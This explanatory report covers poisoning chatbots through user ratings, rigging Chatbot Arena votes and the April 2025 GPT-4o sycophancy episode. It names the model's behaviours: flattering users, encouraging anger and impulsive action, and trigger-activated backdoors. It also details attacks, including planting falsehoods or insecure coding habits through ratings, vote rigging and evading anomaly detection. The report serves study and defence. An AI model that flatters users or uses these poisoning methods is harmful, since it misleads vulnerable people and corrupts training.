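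The most likely reason is that real users' ratings were less often deliberately false than the simulated ones. Paid workers agreed that 92% of the answers users had liked in ordinary conversations were good, and 81% in adversarial conversations. Trolls who flipped their labels would have produced a much lower figure. People who insult a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly, and a developer who excluded them for rudeness would lose some valid feedback. Much of the disagreement came from ordinary differences of opinion, which a filter for trolls can't resolve. For example, paid workers thought that 53% of the answers users had marked as nonsensical were good.

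User data still improved a smaller version of the chatbot in tests. Training directly on the thumbs reactions raised the share of answers that a reward model rated as good from 83.3% to 85.1%. When the team first trained a reward model on those reactions and used it to relabel the chatbot's messages, the share rose to 89.5%. A reward model learns from many users, so a few odd ratings have less influence on the labels it assigns. The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, also learned from paid workers' labels and separate safety data. Human judges rated 94.4% of its answers as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

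### When the trolls are the majority

Cross-validation depends on honest users outweighing hostile ones, because it treats disagreement with the rest of the data as a sign of falsehood. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes a method that can work even when most users lie. The method comes from automated essay grading, where several examiners mark the same essay and some are stricter than others. In Ilagan's version, several users label the same message, and a statistical technique called latent class analysis infers how each user behaves.

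The technique assumes that every message belongs to one of two groups, and that each user has a fixed probability of saying "safe" for each group. Both the groups and the probabilities are unknown at the start, so an algorithm first guesses the groups and estimates each user's probabilities from that guess. It then uses those probabilities to sort the messages again, and repeats the estimating and sorting until the results settle. The algorithm doesn't use the text of the messages, so it needs little computing power and runs on an ordinary computer.

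Suppose one honest user is right 95% of the time and four trolls are wrong 95% of the time. The honest user labels a message unsafe, and the trolls all label it safe. A majority vote would record it as safe. But if the developer knows how often each user is right, the same labels are strong evidence that the message is unsafe. The chance of getting them is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, if the message is unsafe, and 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, if it is safe. Each troll's label is as informative as the honest user's, because the developer can reverse the troll's answer.

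But the algorithm can't identify which users are lying, because the same labels would fit equally well if the four were honest and the one were the troll. Ilagan acknowledges that "trust has to be put somewhere" and assumes that the larger group of messages is the safe one, which is reasonable for the replies of a decent chatbot. The assumption could fail in a small batch that happened to contain mostly unsafe messages, and the method would then reverse every label.

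In the experiments, 50 simulated users labelled 200 messages, with five randomly assigned users per message. When 90% of users were trolls who each gave the wrong label 95% of the time, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When the trolls mostly chose labels at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, because random labels contain no information about the message. An attacker who knew of this defence could spoil the data by voting at random, but could not steer the model towards a chosen answer that way.

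The random assignment also matters because gaslight trolls did their damage by choosing what to submit, which Ilagan's users could not do. But the method needs about five times as many labels per user as Ju and colleagues' approach, by Ilagan's estimate, and requires users to read messages from other people's conversations. It also cannot handle a user who has given only one kind of label, so the developer must drop anyone who marks everything safe, including honest users who saw only safe messages. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the two approaches directly.

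The assumption about the larger group is hard to apply to preference training. When a developer shows two answers in random order, the better one should be on the left about as often as on the right. A few comparisons from a trusted reference set could instead show which users tend to be right.

### Newer filters

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, have since applied the same statistical idea to preference training. Their method simultaneously estimates how reliable each rater is and which answer is better, then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. Standard methods take the majority's choice and treat a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-zero vote.

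The gains were mostly small. On a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6% with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained in the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Of the two other training methods tested, only SimPO, a variant of DPO, improved much more than DPO did. The raters worked on research datasets and nobody had asked them to lie, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against an attack.

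It would also be difficult to use on a live chatbot. It needs several people to rate the same pair of answers, but usually only one person sees and rates a chatbot's answer. Most users also rarely rate answers. Huang and colleagues found that the raters with the lowest reliability scores were mainly people who had labelled very few examples, so the scores were weak evidence of how good those raters were. A hostile user with many new accounts would look much like many honest users who rate occasionally.

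Developers can now get around some of these limits by having a language model read the feedback. Jin and colleagues started with WildChat, the collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They dropped users with more than 100 conversations because many of them appeared to be sending instructions generated by a program. They also used a language model to select people who gave meaningful feedback. They then had a chatbot rewrite its poor answers in response to users' complaints, and discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored lower than the original.

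Filtering by the reward model, the last stage, raised the chatbot's gains from training from 2.5 to 23.4 points on the test with real users' requests, and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. The filter removed unclear requests and unhelpful complaints as well as harmful ones, so these figures don't isolate the effect of hostile users. The developer also has to trust the reward model, because its mistaken preferences will pass into the training data.

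A language model can make distinctions that a safety classifier can't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is honest and useful to that person, but a chatbot that learned from it might give everyone vegan recipes. The paper used one model to find corrections in conversations and another, Gemini 3 Flash, to decide whether each should apply to all future users who ask the same question.

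Any filter also changes whose opinions count. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harmfulness verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those reversals may have been corrections, but a developer would need trusted labels to tell. Scores based on agreement don't help when most honest raters share an error, because those raters will look the most reliable.

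Much of this work deals with careless or inconsistent raters, and research on deliberate attacks has moved more slowly. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still describes a gap in defences for models trained on stored preference data, especially against attackers who flip selected votes to steer a model towards a particular behaviour. It proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped votes, no matter which ones the attacker chooses.

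## Can a few hostile users still get through?

In the SafetyMix experiments, filters missed the gaslight trolls, who all told the same narrow kind of lie. Later experiments suggest that a single persistent user could do something similar from an ordinary chatbot account, though nobody has shown that this works against a large developer's defences.

### Planting a falsehood with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who, like any user, can only type prompts and rate the replies. The attacker can't write the chatbot's answers, so they must get the chatbot to produce a falsehood before they can reward it.

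To teach the model a falsehood, the attacker words requests so that the model sometimes gives the false answer, ideally about half the time, and otherwise gives the true one. The attacker then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones. The attacker needs this mix because there would be nothing to reward if the model never gave the false answer, and the reward would change little if it always did. After the developer trains on these ratings, the model may also favor the falsehood when someone asks an ordinary question about the subject.

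The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, and the team checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% came from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preference data. The training method, KTO, uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of individual answers and doesn't need comparisons between two answers.

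The attacker tried to plant facts about imaginary things (such as an animal called a "wag"), false financial news, and a habit of writing code that skips a security check. For comparison, the team tested an attacker who could insert false answers directly into the training data without having to coax them out of the model. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's access | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
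|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary things | Direct access to the data | 97% | 93% |
| Imaginary things | Ordinary user | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | Ordinary user | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure code | Ordinary user | 53% | 60% |

The ordinary user reached 65% on the imaginary things when they added the question they hoped to influence to each request, and 51% when they didn't. The model's general ability barely changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 63.2% before the direct-access attack and 62.9% after it. Its scores also held steady after the ordinary user's attacks, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the attacks.

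Most of the high rates come from two-option multiple-choice questions, which are easy to attack, and a model that picks a false answer from a list won't necessarily give it in conversation. When the team asked open-ended questions about the imaginary things or the financial news, the model went back to its original answers, even when the attacker had supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

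Insecure code is the more worrying result. The multiple-choice figure of 53% is close to what guessing would give, but the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its own programs, with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing what it knows with a new "fact". Programmers sometimes switch off this security check, so the model had probably seen the insecure version many times before the attack.

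The attack was much weaker with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, than with KTO. The paper reports an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones with DPO. It calls the DPO and KTO results comparable, which overstates their similarity.

### Why more honest data may not help

Many thousands of honest ratings outweigh a few hundred false ones when everyone is rating answers to the same question. But ten thousand ratings of recipes and essays do not counter a false claim about the stock market, a subject on which the attacker may have supplied all the feedback.

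Hillel and colleagues tested this by mixing honest data with the false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. If the developer counted at most 20 ratings per account, an attacker would need only five accounts to supply 100. However, 10,000 ordinary examples is a small number. Even BlenderBot 3 collected more than nine times as many thumbs reactions, and a popular service might collect millions of ratings. Nobody has run this test at that scale.

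The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data comes from an attack on training text rather than user feedback. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted bad documents in the text from which a model first learns to predict words. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to create a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

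The team trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The same number may work at every size partly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the additional clean text.

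Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in later training, when they taught an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so honest data may help more when it comes after an attack than when it is mixed in with the hostile data.

The attacker in these experiments supplied documents and training examples, not ratings, and so could write exactly what the model was to learn. A user who only rates answers must first get the model to write it. We therefore can't take the near-constant number of 250 as the number of bad ratings that would corrupt a chatbot.

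Adding clean data can even make weak data poisoning stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with outdated names. When Michael later asked about other things, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its replies. After the team added 20,000 similar requests from James and Alice, answered with current bird names, the figure rose to 72% for Michael but stayed low for users with other names.

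The first set of examples alone could link the old-fashioned style to either birds or Michael, and the model tends to learn the link to birds. The added examples rule out that link. A developer filtering data may therefore test a suspicious batch by itself, find it harmless, and then mix it with clean data that brings out the effect. But Clarke and colleagues found that the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. Unrelated data alone didn't produce the effect, and most of what honest users ask would be unrelated to any given attack.

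### Rigging a public ranking

Two studies from January 2025 examined false votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare unnamed chatbots. Both simulated their attacks on about 1.7 million past votes, so neither affected the real ranking.

An attacker who wants to promote one chatbot must first recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a simple program that counted the words in each answer could identify most models more than 95% of the time, given well-chosen questions. The attacker then voted for the chosen model whenever it appeared. Moving a model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, though moving one top model down a single place took 3,125.

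The site picks the models at random, so attackers must submit many questions before the model they want to promote appears. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to fourth took 322 votes but 18,000 questions, and lifting it to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 questions. The model already had more than 47,000 votes, but these did little to hold its rank in place, because models with nearly equal scores change places easily.

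Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can help a favourite model even by voting on pairs that don't include it, because the site calculates all the scores together. For example, voting against a model just above the favourite lowers that model's score and may let the favourite overtake it. With 20,000 votes, counting every pair the attacker saw, this method raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the favourite appeared. The abstract mentions gains from "hundreds" of votes, but the main experiments used 20,000. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

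Min and colleagues also tried several defences:

- Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack, in which the user abstained whenever the favourite was absent.
- A test for unusual voting patterns caught the stronger attack at first. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.
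- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past win rates still left the attacker with a gain of six or seven places, even at the strictest setting tested.

Raising the attacker's costs looks more promising. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attacker facing no defences would spend about $440, mostly on building the program that recognises the favourite. If the site ignored or discounted repeated questions, the attacker would need a new question and a new recognition program for each attempt, at about $2.20. The 18,000 questions needed to lift the fifth-ranked model by one place would then cost about $40,000. The site already had bot detection and usage limits, and was adding logins and puzzles.

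That might not deter everyone now that so much depends on the ranking. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the company behind the site, now called Arena, is valued at $3.1 billion. Arena also sells developers detailed analyses based on its users' feedback, so rigged votes could mislead those developers as well as the public.

A ranking is still much simpler than a chatbot. Each model on the site has a single score, and a vote changes that score directly. In preference training, a vote has to change how a large network answers questions that nobody has rated. The Arena studies show that false votes can affect a ranking even when many other votes are honest, and that they can get past some filters. They don't show that such votes would change a chatbot's answers if used in training.

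### How far the experiments carry over

Several results suggest that teaching a chatbot through false ratings is harder than the highest figures imply. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training models with DPO on data in which 10% of the comparisons favoured answers hostile to AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those comparisons, but the preference only partly carried over to their own answers to new questions. This may be because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another without directly making the preferred answer likely. This fits the weak DPO result in *LLM Hypnosis* and the gap it reports between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

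Theory is similarly divided. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who can only add preference data may need a lot of it, and a 2026 study in which flipping a small, carefully chosen set of existing preferences was enough. Ordinary users are in the weaker position because they can add ratings but can't search through everyone else's and change the most useful ones.

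Some training doesn't use people's ratings. For example, a developer can reward a model for solving a mathematics problem correctly and check the answer by rule. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that preference attacks can't affect this kind of training as long as the developer controls the whole process. Developers still want to know what people prefer when training for tone, helpfulness or judgement, because rules for these are hard to write, so that training isn't protected in the same way.

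The simulated pipeline in *LLM Hypnosis* also lacked a real developer's defences. Nobody capped the attacker's ratings, compared them with other users' or tested the new model on the attacked subject before release. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They tried their requests on GPT-5, a far larger model, and it produced the false statement in 43% of attempts. This shows that a stronger model can produce false answers for an attacker to reward, but the team didn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, so the test doesn't show whether it would have learned from them.

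### Has anyone done it?

A news search found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a deployed chatbot through its ratings. The closest confirmed attacks are the false spam reports to Gmail, which targeted its spam filter. Chat logs do contain users' approval of harmful answers. Liu and colleagues reproduce one real example, but nothing in it suggests the user was trying to influence later training.

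Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous Reddit user has claimed to have rigged votes there to win bets on which model would rank first. The site replied that such an attack would fail, and the claim remains unverified.

People who openly try to poison AI systems tend to use web pages rather than ratings. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Coordinated groups like this once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a web page without any training, so this may have been closer to Tay's "repeat after me" than to a lasting change in a model. Ratings may have attracted less interest because publishing false text is easier than submitting hundreds of ratings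 and waiting for the next version of the model.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that ratings are safe. Outsiders can't see the ratings a company trains on, and the company may not be able to tell a planted error from the errors chatbots make anyway.

### What makes an attack quiet

Tay's attackers wanted an audience and got one within hours. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot for months needs to avoid attention, which is easier if the target is so narrow that few honest ratings or reference questions cover it. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the model behaves normally for any tester who doesn't know the trigger. A narrow target usually limits the damage, because a falsehood about something few people ask about will mislead few people. An insecure coding habit is an exception, since the same insecure line can appear in many programs.

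Plausible content is also less likely to provoke complaints. A program that skips a security check can still run and fetch the right data. Most users who receive it will see that it works and may well approve it, so honest ratings could reinforce the behavior the attacker introduced.

The attacker doesn't have to break any rules, either. The service invites everyone to ask questions and rate answers, so a filter has to rely on patterns of behaviour, which an attacker can disguise by giving honest ratings on other subjects. The method in *LLM Hypnosis* is still conspicuous in one way, because its requests are worded so that the answer could come out either true or false, and few ordinary users would send dozens of those about the same subject. A developer could look for such requests by examining them along with the ratings, but the experiments didn't test this check.

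## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on users' approval?

The best-known failure of training on user feedback involved no attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version before its release liked it, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

### Learning from users' choices

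GPT-4o had been learning from users' preferences long before that update. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

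Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this method showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company entered one anonymously on Chatbot Arena, also called LM Arena, visitors liked it far more than expected. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024 and stayed the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that it had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users.

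The Arena result was weaker confirmation than it looked. Arena visitors choose between two answers, as ChatGPT's users do, so a model trained on one group's choices should do well with the other. A high rank couldn't show whether people were picking the more accurate answer or the more pleasing one.

The first odd reports reached OpenAI in March 2025, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe these emails in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into the emails. In late March, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that staff called GG.

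### How version HH won

The next update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers built many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, later known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, and the product team considered the return rate an important measure.

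Neither OpenAI nor the Times gives the size of HH's lead, so it is unclear whether users preferred HH strongly or only slightly.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which it runs a model on prepared questions, also looked good. But none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with users who wanted help causing harm. The company knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related issues such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

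Before each release, experienced OpenAI employees talk to the new model to judge how it behaves, which the company calls a "vibe check". Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers identified the problem as sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts may describe the same objection, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone.

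A few experts disliked HH, but its test results were good and OpenAI released it. The company later said it had done so because users responded well in the A/B test, and that this was the wrong call. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

### Complaints and rollback

Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. People were deliberately looking for ridiculous answers by then, so these examples show how far the model would go but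 not how often it flattered people in ordinary use. OpenAI also described more serious behaviour, such as encouraging anger and urging people to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

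Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt, which OpenAI could change without retraining the model. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old system prompt. If the text is genuine, the prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe".

Users had thus approved of HH in the test and condemned it in public, but the two groups saw the model under different conditions. People in the test reacted to answers in their own conversations, and OpenAI combined their ratings, choices and usage into totals. Critics on X and Reddit could compare screenshots and see ChatGPT giving the same praise to everyone. Users who hadn't seen other people's replies, such as the one about soggy cereal, could more easily enjoy being told that their own business idea was promising.

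The critics were also a self-selected group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. No published figures show whether most of those users disliked HH, or whether its ratings fell after the release. OpenAI monitored user feedback over the weekend, but it hasn't separated the effect of that feedback from that of the public complaints.

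### What caused the flattery?

OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The second, on 2 May, was more detailed and more cautious. The company's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to make the model sycophantic. Together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and so was "likely amplifying" the shift.

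An invented example shows how a new reward can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores one point more than a flattering answer on the main reward, but two points less on the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though users' opinions and the standards behind the main reward haven't changed.

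The Times reported that OpenAI's teams had examined HH and reached a firmer conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Lambert (2025), a specialist in this kind of training, reached a similar view from outside the company in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, and that the chatbot could score well too easily. Thumbs ratings normally come from the person who wrote the prompt, and the post quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that this arrangement probably causes sycophancy.

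To measure the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would need to train the same update with and without it and compare the two models. OpenAI reported no such test in either of its explanations.

The history of GG also suggests that the thumbs reward was not the only cause. During the episode, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the March version OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI says it introduced the new reward with HH, so the reward can't explain GG's behaviour. The older training on side-by-side choices might, though nobody has published a test of that either. Thumbs ratings may also have influenced GG in some other way, because OpenAI's first explanation describes them as a routine part of how it teaches its models.

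Users' approval could therefore have done damage both when OpenAI trained HH and when it chose HH over the other versions. The evidence is stronger for the choice. OpenAI has admitted that it released HH because users in the test liked it, but its account of the training is still provisional.

Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people using it. Lambert disagreed and called it a training and evaluation error, adding that the people who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention. The Times later reported that HH won partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily, which complicates this defence without refuting it. Engineers can train a model without thinking about retention, and the company can still end up with a flattering one if it picks the version that brings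 the most people back.

### After the rollback

OpenAI went back only as far as GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model therefore remained sycophantic, though less absurdly so. That spring, according to the Journal report that Low reposted, the company declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and devoted more resources to the problem.

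The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only about three and a half days, so it can't account for most of this harm. The concern is GPT-4o's behaviour over many months.

It is also hard to tell how many of these people would have become ill anyway. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With that many people, some crises would coincide with heavy chatbot use whatever the chatbot said. But some doctors think a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a delusional person can trigger or worsen an episode. In October 2025, Altman acknowledged that people in a fragile state could get worse while using a model like GPT-4o.

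GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. This time OpenAI trained directly against sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

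The live results are more persuasive than the test results, because a model trained on a sycophancy score should do well on a test that resembles that score. Both sets of figures depend on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy. OpenAI also continued to learn from users through GPT-5's router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. The company trained the router continuously on signals that included which answers people preferred.

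### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from most accounts when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected within hours, often under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. Others objected mainly to losing their choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how many of ChatGPT's users agreed with them.

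These people had reasons besides flattery to miss GPT-4o. Some found it more creative than its successor or had built their working methods around it. Warmth is also different from sycophancy, since a chatbot can be kind to someone while telling them they are wrong. But GPT-4o was both warm and sycophantic, so a developer who sees only that users preferred it can't tell which quality they want.

Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier, adding small remarks such as "Good question", while trying not to make it more sycophantic. OpenAI said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy, in an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Some users saw this as another way of taking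 GPT-4o away.

In October, Turley declared another "code orange", this time over competition, and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Altman said that month that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company later offered a choice of personalities.

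In December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top rankings such as LM Arena. The Journal understood these signals to include one-click feedback from users, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI replied that it balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. It gave no figures for the weight of feedback before or after the change, so outsiders can't judge the size of the change.

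### Retirement and lawsuits

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying subscribers could use it and had to select it from a menu for every new chat. According to To Vima's article, that 0.1% may still have been hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the decision. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

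The notice attributed the timing to low usage and to improvements in newer models. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm.

OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These controls let the company satisfy people who want a warmer chatbot without changing the default for everyone. But they don't prevent sycophancy, because the people flattery harms most may be among those who choose the warmest setting.

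Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing involving ChatGPT users. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent.

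No court has yet tested these allegations, which go further than OpenAI's admission that it had misjudged its users' feedback. Bernard and Hendrix report no new evidence from the suits about how much weight OpenAI gave to users' ratings.

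## Do ordinary users reward flattery?

OpenAI has not published how strongly users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o in its A/B test. Other researchers have measured what people reward in a chatbot's answers, and most found some preference for agreement. That preference was usually modest, and its size depended on who was judging and what the alternative was.

### Agreement in existing ratings

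*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to find out whether human ratings encourage sycophancy. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer, holding the others constant.

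Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of approval, though not always the best. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise equal, agreeing with the user would raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56% at most. That difference matters little in one comparison, but training can magnify it.

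An answer can also match a user's beliefs because the user is right. Sharma and colleagues allowed for truthfulness in their regression but gave one estimate for all users, whether right or wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta separated users who were right from those who were wrong. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. On a sample of 299 answers, the model's verdicts matched those of human labellers 92% of the time.

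They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and a collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions. Community Alignment holds choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture a range of values. For each collection, the team took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

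| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The margins are in percentage points. In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

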